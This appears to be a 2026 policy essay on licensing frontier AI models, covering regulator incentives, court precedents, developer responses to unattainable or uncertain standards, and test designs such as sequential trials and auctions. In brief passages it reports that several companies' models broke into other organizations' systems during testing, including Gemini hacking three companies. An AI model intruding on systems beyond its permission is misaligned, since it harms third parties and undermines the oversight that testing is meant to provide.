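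The FDA's history shows where the asymmetry comes from. In 1960 a company applied for US approval of thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies, and the following year President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. Few, if any, officials have become national heroes by approving a drug quickly. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) traces much of the agency's authority to its reputation for protecting the public, which its officials guard carefully. It is also hard for the agency to reverse the approval of a bad drug without admitting a mistake, whereas it can approve a delayed drug later.

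Carpenter and Ezell similarly expect a regulator to set a higher bar for release than the company would. That higher bar may still be right, since companies have their own reasons to underestimate risk. Refusing can also bring blame. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval. In a 2002 study Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when they treated diseases with richer patient organizations and more press coverage. If refusing the model in the example would bring 9 units of blame, the regulator has 10 units at stake instead of 1, and will approve at any risk below 1 in 100, which matches society's interests.

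AI companies can press their complaints much more effectively than most patients can. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government had its own reason to settle with Anthropic, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. A regulator could easily face more pressure to approve an AI system than its benefits justify.

The formula also fails for the largest risks, because officials can lose their jobs only once. A catastrophe might do 10 million units of harm, a thousand times as much as before, but the regulator's blame would still be 1,000.

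| | Serious harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release to society | 100 | 100 |
| Harm to society if things go wrong | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Release is worthwhile if the risk is below | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Regulator's credit for approving | 1 | 1 |
| Regulator's blame if things go wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Regulator approves if the risk is below | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

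The official in this example is ten times too strict about ordinary harms and a hundred times too lenient about catastrophes. The numbers are invented, and a real official would also care about the public, but the example weakens the common assumption that regulators always err toward caution. People who worry mainly about extinction also have reason to distrust an agency's discretion.

### Is the answer always no?

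In an essay written in late June 2026, Ball predicted that officials would refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos until somebody produced a standard that reassured them. Ball thought the officials themselves did not know what would make them comfortable with such a model. Ball agreed with the administration that the dangers were real, and had warned about them while working there.

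Taken literally, the prediction failed within two weeks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general sale by July 9, although the government did not finalize its framework until early August. Officials may have found a private standard that satisfied them. Either way, each company negotiated approval after an initial refusal, which looks more like permission by waiver than a ban.

Ball's argument about learning has held up better. People learn which safeguards work by watching what happens when the public uses a model, and in Ball's words, "You cannot purely think your way to safety." A regulator that allows no release without a standard may therefore never get the experience it needs to write one. A limited release to trusted partners can provide some of that experience, though carefully chosen companies will not attack a model as criminals would. Whether a wider release is worth the remaining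 risk depends on how bad the worst mistake could be.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, considers an "FDA for AI" a bad idea and the 2026 arrangement worse. In its view, formal approval slows innovation and makes regulatory capture and political interference more likely. But an agency like the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, explain its decisions, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress gave it. Cato found little of this in the government's treatment of Anthropic, and wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

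The comparison is mostly fair, but formal procedures achieve less than Cato suggests. In 2001 reproductive health groups asked the FDA to let women buy the morning-after pill without a prescription. The agency's scientific advisers supported the change, but political appointees delayed it for years. In 2011, when the FDA was ready to remove the last age limits on one version of the pill, the health secretary overruled it. A federal judge finally ordered the change in 2013 and called the government's conduct arbitrary. The written standard and the official record allowed the judge to show that politics had decided the matter. But the process still took 12 years, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

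### What the law may require of a licensor

An AI licensing standard that every applicant fails would let officials refuse anyone, including people they dislike. The US Supreme Court ruled on similar discretion in a free speech case. In 1963 police arrested the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth for marching in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city's law let officials refuse a permit whenever they thought that the public's welfare, safety, morals or convenience required it. The Court overturned his conviction in 1969, holding that a license to speak must depend on "narrow, objective, and definite standards."

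Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, identify four safeguards that the Court has required when the government licenses speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They think an AI approval system could satisfy these requirements. But a regulator with an unverifiable standard could almost never meet the burden of justifying a refusal.

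Courts may not insist on that safeguard. In a 1990 case about licenses for adult businesses in Dallas, the lead opinion said the city did not have the burden of proof, partly because a business has enough at stake to go to court itself. The same is true of a company with a billion-dollar model. In 2002 the Court also excused Chicago's permits for large events in parks from the special procedures, because the city issued them without regard to what people wanted to say. It still expected adequate standards and a chance of effective judicial review. Clear criteria are therefore among the most likely of the four safeguards to be required by courts.

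De Mooy would let a model go on sale by default if the government had not finished its review in time. But deadlines can push an agency into decisions it is not ready to make. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA had approved just before its deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed some of their data. A hasty approval would be permanent for a model that anyone can download, whereas the government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, as it did with Fable 5.

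All of this applies only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model's help. They doubt that this protection extends to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, because people don't use weights to communicate with each other. A court might also treat a safety test as a rule about dangerous conduct rather than ideas. If it didn't, the government could still try to show that the rule was narrow enough and served a compelling purpose, such as preventing a biological attack. In 2010, the Supreme Court accepted national security as a reason for restricting speech when it upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even peaceful legal training.

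The closest precedent involves the Commerce Department itself. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish encryption software online, because the government classed online publication as an export. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in 1999, finding that the rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case but never did, because the government had loosened its rules. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein, now makes a similar argument against export controls on AI models. Federal appeals courts still disagree about when the First Amendment protects computer code. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ball urging lawyers to work out who, besides the AI companies, could bring such a case. If the courts decide that a model is not speech, a developer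 that loses its license will have to rely on ordinary administrative law, which offers very little protection if the government has used export controls again.

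## What such standards do to developers' incentives

A developer that expects little help from the courts must still decide, before applying for a license, how much to spend on safety. That depends on how high the regulator sets the threshold (the level of safety at which a model passes) and on whether the developer knows that level.

### How a higher bar can reduce effort

Suppose a license is worth $100 million to a developer. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and could represent, for instance, the share of expert teams that fail to break a model's safeguards. Reaching level s costs, in millions of dollars,

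20s/(1 − s)

Safety improvements become much more expensive as the safety level s rises. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 costs $20 million, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 costs $100 million. Perfect safety is unattainable because the cost grows without limit as s approaches 1.

The regulator approves any model at or above the threshold, so a developer gains nothing extra by exceeding it. The developer therefore either stops exactly at the threshold or does not try to reach it.

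| Threshold | Cost of meeting it ($ million) | Profit from complying ($ million) | Safety the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 180 | −80 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1,980 | −1,880 | 0 |

The highest threshold the developer will meet is the one that costs as much as the license is worth:

20s/(1 − s) = 100

s = 5/6

If the threshold is above 5/6, or about 0.83, the developer gives up on the license and does only the safety work that serves its own interests, such as securing the model against theft. The table shows this baseline as zero. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore ends all safety work beyond the baseline.

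Something similar happened in Chicago after officials began judging schools by how many students scored above a proficiency line. In a 2010 study, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that scores rose for students in the middle but not for the weakest, who had little chance of reaching the line. Teachers had apparently concentrated on students who might cross it.

Less safety work does not endanger the public if the refused model stays in the laboratory and nobody there uses it. People who want a strict standard want that outcome. But the model can do harm if the developer uses it privately, loses it to thieves or releases it where it needs no license, and it would have been safer if the threshold had been 0.8.

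### What waivers reward

Suppose a license is worth $100 million, the safety threshold is 0.9, no developer meets it, and officials sometimes grant a waiver. If the chance of a waiver is 30 percent regardless of the model's safety, a developer that does no safety work expects to earn $30 million, while one that spends $20 million to reach 0.5 expects only $10 million. If spending $10 million on lobbying would raise the chance to 50 percent, the developer's expected income would rise by $20 million, so it would hire lobbyists.

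Now suppose the chance of a waiver equals s, so that a model at 0.4 has a 40 percent chance. The developer's expected profit is

100s − 20s/(1 − s)

which is highest when s is about 0.55. The developer spends about $25 million on safety and expects a profit of about $31 million. Effort returns, though it stays below the 0.8 that an attainable threshold would have produced. A regulator that reliably waived the rule for every model at 0.8 would get 0.8, but it would then be enforcing a lower threshold under another name.

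The prospect of a waiver gives developers a reason to make models safer only if they know that safer models get waivers more often. This is hard to learn when cautious officials refuse by default, because developers learn little from a long run of refusals about what would have succeeded. Officials also have to be able to tell which models are safer. If they cannot distinguish a model at 0.8 from one at 0.5, even an honest regulator will reward something it can see, such as the length of the safety report.

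The example treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure, and it assumes that the cost of safety never changes. If research halved the costs, a threshold of 0.9 would cost $90 million and the developer would comply. It would pay up to $10 million for that research, provided it believed that the regulator would not relax the rule first. This is how technology forcing is supposed to work. The example also ignores competition, although a license is worth more to a developer whose competitors fail to get one. It leaves out lawsuits and reputation too, which give developers reasons to make a model safe even if no license is at stake.

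### Guessing where the line is

In June 2026 developers did not know the government's threshold. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that people tend to over-comply when this kind of uncertainty is modest and under-comply when it is large.

Under a rule such as "reasonable care," a court decides how much care was required after the harm has happened. People who don't know what the court will demand face two opposite incentives. The court may be lenient, so some careless people will pay nothing, which makes care less worthwhile. But each additional bit of care not only prevents harm but also lowers the chance of being found liable at all, which makes care more worthwhile.

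The second incentive is strong when the possible standards are close together, because a small step then changes the odds a lot. When they are far apart, each step barely changes the odds, and the first incentive outweighs the second. An earlier version of the work, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), shows that people may over-comply even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

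The same thing happens in the licensing example. Suppose the developer believes every threshold within some range is equally likely. In each row below, the range is centered on 0.7.

| Where the threshold might be | Safety the developer chooses | Chance of a license | Expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 | 0.7 | 100% | 53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% | 20 |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.65 | 42% | 5 |

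A developer that is slightly unsure where the threshold lies will meet the highest level it might be set at, to be sure of passing. If the developer is very unsure, guaranteeing a pass becomes too expensive, so it does less than it would under a known threshold and risks failing.

Developers' incentives also depend on the penalty for narrowly missing the standard. Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty may make people over-comply if those who fall just short must pay for all the harm, but makes them under-comply if violators pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. A license resembles the first arrangement, since a developer that narrowly misses the standard loses the whole market. A limited license, such as permission to sell to vetted customers, would reduce that loss and so weaken the incentive to do more than necessary.

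Whether a company wants clear rules depends on what those rules would be. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), which summarizes research by Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, explains that a firm can benefit from uncertainty when it needs advance approval from a cautious regulator. The same would hold for an unattainable standard, because a clear rule would mean certain refusal while a vague one would leave some chance of approval. A company that expects to pass has an interest in clear rules. In the full paper, Baker and Raskolnikov find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear.

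The AI industry seems to have moved toward the second view. In the Hyperdimensional essay, Ball compares it with the cryptocurrency industry, where even libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after several years of unpredictable enforcement. Clearer rules may also improve behavior. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article that sets aside the usual theory of deterrence, finds that lower uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions.

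### A weak rule on the wrong firm

A legislature that found its standard unattainable might lower it and apply it only to businesses that use AI models. This can make products less safe. Many AI products involve two firms, a general developer that builds the model and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps into a medical assistant. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone.

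In the simplest version of the game, the general developer first raises safety to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The specialist then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Customers pay an amount equal to the final safety level, and the firms share this revenue. If they split it equally and there is no regulation, each firm raises safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of about 0.19.

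Now suppose the specialist must reach a safety level of at least 0.4, below the 0.5 the two firms were already achieving. The general developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach 0.4 anyway to sell the product. Safety then falls to 0.4. The general developer's profit rises slightly, to 0.20, while the specialist's falls to 0.04. A floor of 0.3 would have changed nothing, because the general developer would have earned more by continuing to invest. The paper's example uses a floor of 0.49, which also lowers safety.

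The researchers proved that some weak floor always has this effect, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share. Their proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment, customers pay in proportion to safety, and nobody evades the rule. The assumption about customers is the most doubtful, since buyers often cannot tell how safe a model is. Nobody has shown the effect in a real AI market.

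Regulating both firms can reverse the result. If the general developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The firms could not rely on a private promise, because the specialist would profit by cutting its investment at the last step. A rule can help companies that want to be more careful but do not trust each other.

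### What companies have already done

Some companies have withheld AI products or stopped using them rather than risk a violation. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new models that handle both images and text in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The blog aritang summarizes a 2026 newspaper column by the economist Roland Fryer about employers who abandoned hiring software after Illinois banned discriminatory uses of AI. According to Fryer, the software had chosen better than human recruiters, but the employers did not want the legal risk of a vague law. Both cases concern uncertain rules rather than unattainable ones, and both accounts come from critics of the rules.

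Developers threaten to leave a jurisdiction more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. A few days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Legislators who hear such a threat have trouble telling whether the company cannot meet the standard or wants one that costs less to meet.

Companies that help define the test may make it easier. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, each state chose its own tests and its own definition of proficiency while working toward an unreachable national target. A federal study later found that 15 states had lowered their standards in at least one subject or grade between 2005 and 2007. Developers could also lower their standards under a law that lets each of them write its own safety plan. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier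 Essay* (2026) accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another "for real." Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Keeping two documents is not itself cheating, but if the legal one requires less, an inspector who checks compliance with it learns little about how the company makes decisions.

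Large companies also cope better with expensive rules. In the licensing example, a developer that values a license at $1 billion will meet any threshold up to about 0.98, while one that values it at $20 million will go no higher than 0.5. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the costs of approval more easily than startups. Lyons adds that companies have fewer ways to compete when they must standardize their products to get a license.

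The best evidence that costly rules can favor large companies comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites shared data with fewer outside companies after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The websites dropped small companies more often than large ones, and Google's share of the market grew. Large companies could meet that rule, but a standard that no developer can meet would not help incumbents in the same way, unless they could keep selling models they had already released or were better at getting waivers.

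### What remains a prediction

Ball argues that delay could be particularly damaging to AI companies. Frontier models are extremely expensive to train, and developers recover much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. If that period lasts four months and sales are steady, each week of waiting costs the developer about 6 percent of the revenue. In the licensing example, a review that reduced the value of the license from $100 million to $80 million would lower the highest threshold the developer would meet from 0.83 to 0.8. A slow regulator may therefore get less safety for its trouble. (Ball's essay carries a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's.)

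The argument is strongest when a delay affects one company, as it did when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5. If every developer waits equally long, competitors' models arrive later too, so the profitable months may only come later. Foreign companies would not have to wait, but they may depend on American releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It expects that if American releases were delayed longer, the real gap would stay about the same or widen, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from. American companies would still lose revenue, although not necessarily to Chinese ones.

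The claim that such standards would push developers abroad is also mostly a prediction. The events of June 2026 did not drive any leading American developer overseas, and Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq that November. A developer could escape a rule about training by training elsewhere, but if the rule covered sales, it would still need a license to sell to Americans.

A developer could also keep its model for its own use. If a refused model is still worth $40 million as an internal research tool, the license adds only $60 million to its value, and the highest threshold the developer will meet falls to 0.75. There is no clear case of a company keeping a model private to avoid a license, but this would be a serious loophole because models can cause harm before release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic,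 Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. Testing before public release would have come too late to prevent at least some of these incidents.

A rule can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. If a developer must report any dangerous ability it finds, and may lose its license as a result, it has a reason not to run the test. This incentive exists only when the rule's requirements depend on what the developer knows. If an applicant must prove that its system is safe, missing tests count against it.

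A test that a company chose not to run leaves little trace, so direct evidence that companies avoid testing is scarce. The evidence that they withhold results they already have is better. American law requires chemical companies to report signs that a product poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files and handed over studies they should have reported earlier, and it received more than 10,000.

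AI companies have been inconsistent about disclosing intrusions by their models. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, about four months later. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and announced that it had found three intrusions. It did this after a well-publicized incident at OpenAI, when being caught hiding something similar would have looked very bad.

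### Restraint without a rule

Companies sometimes hold back a model when no law requires it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, and separately postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

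Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public for months in early 2026 without a government mandate, as Lyons points out. In late September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. A developer's own interest therefore calls for more than the zero in the licensing example, and a regulator should not assume that every company will do the minimum.

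In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offers an explanation of how a company can benefit from caution. He writes that job candidates choose Anthropic partly for its safety practices, and that Anthropic encourages them to tell the companies they turned down why, which makes those companies more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top." The account is plausible, although Amodei heads the company that benefits.

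Government pressure may also have contributed to the pause. The June suspension was only five months old and Congress was considering new rules, conditions that give a company reason to strengthen its safeguards before officials ask. Other developers might not do the same, particularly if they expect to earn more by releasing while Anthropic waits.

Outsiders also have trouble judging how much Anthropic gave up. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company released Fable 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The essay accepts that the delay in training was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in an investor filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors were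 not alarmed, though index funds were also buying that day.

A company can also rewrite standards it sets for itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safeguards for its fourth level of risk by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had dropped this promise before releasing Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and published the changes. Amodei now wants legislation as well, and Mowshowitz quotes the warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

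## What theory says when the regulator can test

A regulator that distrusts companies' own accounts can test their models itself. Even with the finished model, skilled staff, plenty of computing power and enough time, testing does not help with a standard that no model meets, and it makes only some of the previously uncheckable standards checkable.

### What a test can fix

The argument has three steps.

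1. A test measures a model without improving it, so a standard that no model meets stays out of reach.
2. A test can settle whether a model meets a standard only if the standard concerns what the test measures.
3. Somebody has to choose the test and the pass mark, so officials keep their discretion and use it at an earlier stage.

If the law requires a model to withstand every jailbreak, better government testers will only find the jailbreaks sooner. Developers could still learn from failing. OpenAI updated the safeguards on GPT-5.5 after AISI broke them, and enough rounds of this might eventually allow developers to meet a strict standard. That is a good reason to have government testers, but they can give the same help without a licensing rule.

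A better objection concerns laws that require developers to show that a model is safe. The February version of SB 1047 exempted a developer that could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. A developer with a harmless model might have been unable to do so only because it lacked a good test, which a government laboratory could have supplied. The only reason developers cannot meet such a rule is that nobody can check compliance, so better evidence would let them both meet it and verify that they had.

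Direct testing works well when a company is hiding something it knows. A government road test would have exposed Volkswagen, which knew that its cars broke the rules. Testing works much less well when the developer doesn't know the answer either, such as whether a model will contribute to a disaster in its first five years.

Drug regulators predict harm to millions of people from trials on a few thousand, but an AI model's test results are a poorer guide to real use because of attackers. An AI regulator needs separate evidence that a model's test score predicts the harm the law aims to prevent, and more testing of the same kind does not provide it.

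Moving discretion into the design of the test is still an improvement, because officials who must write one test for all applicants will find it harder to favor a friend than officials who decide company by company. But they could fill the test with hacking tasks, which would hurt a company whose model is good at coding, or set the pass mark just below the score of the best-defended company. They could also change a secret test between applicants.

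### Three hundred trials

Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 1 percent. The regulator draws 300 requests at random from the kinds people actually make, and it approves the system if none of them produces a failure. By the rule of three, a clean result is reasonable evidence that the system complies. A system with failure rate p passes with probability

(1 − p)^300

A system that fails exactly 1 percent of the time just misses the standard, and it passes the test 5 percent of the time. A system that fails 0.5 percent of the time meets the standard but passes only 22 percent of the time, so the regulator wrongly refuses it in nearly four cases out of five. A system that fails 0.1 percent of the time passes 74 percent of the time.

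The regulator can allow a few failures, run more trials, or do both.

| Test | System at 0.1% passes | System at 0.5% passes | System at exactly 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 trials, no failures allowed | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 300 trials, up to 2 failures | Over 99% | 81% | 42% |
| 1,000 trials, up to 4 failures | Over 99% | 44% | 3% |
| 3,000 trials, up to 20 failures | Over 99% | 92% | 3% |

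With 300 trials, a more forgiving pass mark reduces false refusals but increases false approvals. Only a larger sample reduces both. A larger sample is practical if each trial is one question to a chatbot, but if each trial is a week of work by a team of expert attackers, 3,000 trials would occupy one team for more than 57 years. Whatever the sample size, a system with a 0.99 percent failure rate will do almost as well as one at 1 percent, so the regulator has to accept some errors near the threshold.

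If a developer that fails can try again with 300 fresh requests, at no cost and as often as it likes, the system at exactly 1 percent has an even chance of passing within 14 tries without any improvement. A ban on resubmission would prevent this, but it would also make refusal permanent for the 78 percent of systems at 0.5 percent that are wrongly refused.

The regulator can instead limit the number of tries and lengthen each test. If it allows 14 tries, each test must run 559 trials without a failure to keep the overall chance of a false approval at 5 percent. A system with a 0.5 percent failure rate then has a 58 percent chance of passing one of them, up from 22 percent, but the testers may have to run more than 7,800 trials.

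A neater solution is to keep a running score that never resets. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, designed such a procedure for drug trials. Adapted to the 1 percent standard, it could work like this. The score starts at 1. Every clean trial multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and every failure halves it. The regulator approves the system when the score reaches 20. For a system at exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is

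0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1

This is a fair bet, and a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false approval is therefore at most 5 percent, however many trials the developer asks for. A system at 0.5 percent will eventually pass, after about 1,900 trials on average.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also let the regulator pay part of the testing costs of products it approves, since high costs can deter a developer that is unsure of its product. In simulations based on antibiotic data, their procedure produced more than 35 percent more value to society than ordinary fixed trials.

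The score is reliable only if the regulator sees every trial and the system stays the same. A developer should be allowed to start over after repairing its model, but not after changing a few words in the model's instructions, so somebody has to decide how large a change justifies starting over.

Developers can also run tests in secret and show only the good results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that this matters only when the decision maker is unsure how much testing the applicant can do. If the regulator knows that a developer could easily have run a test, it can take a missing result as a bad sign. Direct testing has an advantage because outsiders rarely know how many tests an AI company has run, while the regulator can at least count its own.

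### Licenses that only compliant firms want

Charging for each attempt also deals with resubmission. Suppose a license is worth $100 million and each 300-trial test costs $5 million. A developer at exactly 1 percent has a 4.9 percent chance of passing, so it expects to win $4.9 million, less than the fee, and doesn't apply. A developer at 0.5 percent has about a 22 percent chance, so it expects about $22 million and applies. The fee makes developers act on information about their own systems that the regulator doesn't have.

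*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when a regulator can separate firms perfectly, so that every compliant firm gains by entering the market and no non-compliant firm does. In the model, the regulator sees only how a system behaves when tested. Each firm knows its own system's evidence distribution, which is the probability of each possible test result. A license sets how much the firm may earn given the test result, up to a cap. The regulator offers a menu of licenses and charges a fee for entry. A firm enters if at least one license on the menu would earn it more than the fee on average.

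They proved that a menu with this property exists if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is a credal set, which means a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The set is convex if any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. It is closed if it includes its own edge, so that a system exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant. (The name comes from a branch of probability theory in which such a set represents the beliefs of someone who cannot settle on a single distribution.)

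Many standards require a score, r, to exceed a threshold. A suitable menu exists at every threshold if and only if r is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous. Quasi-convexity means that a mixture of two systems never scores higher than the better of the two. Lower semicontinuity is a technical condition that keeps the non-compliant set closed.

The 1 percent standard qualifies because if two systems each fail at least 1 percent of the time, so does any mixture of them. A checklist often does not qualify. Suppose a model must refuse more than 85 percent of requests for help with hacking and more than 85 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. Model A refuses all the hacking requests but only 80 percent of the biological ones, and Model B does the opposite, so both break the rule. A firm that sends each request to A or B by tossing a coin refuses 90 percent of both kinds and complies.

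Under any license, the coin-tossing firm's expected payoff is the average of A's and B's. If neither A nor B can expect to recover the entry fee, the coin-tossing firm can't either. The regulator must therefore either attract at least one firm that breaks the rule or keep out one that meets it.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, which means refusing some firms that meet the standard. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average, in which case Model A would pass with 90 percent despite its weakness on biological weapons.

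The difficulty is smaller than it looks if the regulator can test the system many times. The proof treats the evidence as a single draw from the system, so the mixture earns an average. A regulator with thousands of independent results could see that the coin-tossing firm refuses 90 percent of each kind of request, and could write a license that rewards that rate. The theorem strictly limits licenses that base rewards on one result at a time, but for longer tests it only suggests a possible problem.

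The model also assumes that firms judge their own compliance correctly. A firm that wrongly believes its system complies will pay the fee and sometimes get a license. The regulator must also control what a license is worth. If a license in the 300-trial example were worth $1 billion and the fee stayed at $5 million, firms with failure rates up to about 1.75 percent would expect to profit from applying.

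Singh and colleagues tried their method on image classifiers. One model had learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background, since 95 percent of the waterbirds in its training pictures appeared over water. A second was trained in a way that made this shortcut less likely. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's license grew to the cap as evidence accumulated, while the first never recovered its fee. In a separate simulation, the rule allowed a gap of up to 0.6 between the rates at which a system gave two groups a favorable result. Firms took part only when their gap was about 0.45 or less, so some compliant firms stayed out. These systems are much simpler than frontier models, and nobody was attacking them.

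### A prize for beating the minimum

A plain pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest to encourage them to do so. The regulator sets a minimum compliance level and uses its own data to test every submitted model. It rejects models below the minimum and allows the others on the market. It then pairs the approved models at random and gives the better one in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review.

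Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays whether or not it wins, and developers cannot recover what they have spent on safety. Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the bonus to a particular developer, and F(z) the share of developers to whom the bonus is worth less than z. Under a plain minimum, every developer that applies spends exactly p. In the auction, its best strategy is to spend

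p + v × F(v) − ∫ F(z) dz, with the integral running from 0 to v

Suppose developers value the bonus at anything from zero to $40 million, with every value equally likely. The formula then reduces to p + v²/80, in millions of dollars. A developer that values the bonus at $20 million spends $5 million more than the minimum requires, and one that values it at $40 million spends $20 million more.

The bonus also attracts applicants. If compliance costs $100 million and a license is worth $95 million, a developer stays out under the plain rule. With a bonus it values at $40 million, the same developer wins often enough to expect a profit of $15 million.

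Bornstein and colleagues calculated that the auction would raise participation by up to 15 percent and average spending on compliance by up to 20 percent, compared with a plain minimum. The figures come from assumptions about how much developers value licenses and bonuses, and no real company or regulator took part. The gain in participation disappears when compliance is so cheap that everyone applies anyway, or so expensive that nobody does.

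They also assume that higher compliance always costs more. To check this, they trained image classifiers to identify people's gender and raised the share of pictures from a minority racial group from 5 to 50 percent. A measure of unequal error rates between the groups fell from about 22.6 to 9.4. Fairness improved with more expensive data, but this result covers only one measure in one kind of system.

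The most important assumption for licensing is that the developer's test data and the regulator's come from the same distribution, so the developer can predict its score. If the distributions differ slightly, the developer will probably spend a little more to be safe, and if they differ a great deal it may spend less, as Craswell and Calfee found for uncertain legal standards.

Both sides may also test on data that differ from real use, and then the auction rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the regulator tests only in English, and a model fails on 0.1 percent of English requests but 5 percent of others. If a fifth of real requests are in other languages, the true failure rate is

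0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

This model breaks the 1 percent standard but passes the 300-trial test 74 percent of the time. A developer competing for the bonus would spend more on improving its English answers and would gain nothing by fixing the rest. A plain minimum has the same weakness, but a contest gives developers a stronger reason to exploit it.

### Release to a few, then decide

A regulator can test a system in conditions closer to real use by letting some people use it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyze a two-stage policy. The regulator first either approves a system for everyone or limits it to a set number of users. It then reviews the results and either fully approves the system or withdraws it.

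In the model, a system benefits its users but may harm everyone else, in proportion to how many people use it. Nobody knows how large the harm will be. The developer ignores most of it and is more optimistic than the regulator. A tax equal to the actual harm would solve the problem if both had the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A tax on the expected harm could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

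A limit on the number of users avoids the difficulty, because the regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs to enforce it. The regulator approves full release at once if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise it sets the size of the test group. If m people use the system, the chance of learning how harmful it is equals (m/k)^a, where k is the number of users that makes learning certain, and a, which is below 1, describes how quickly the chance rises. The best test group is

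m = k × (a × L × N / k)^(1/(1 − a))

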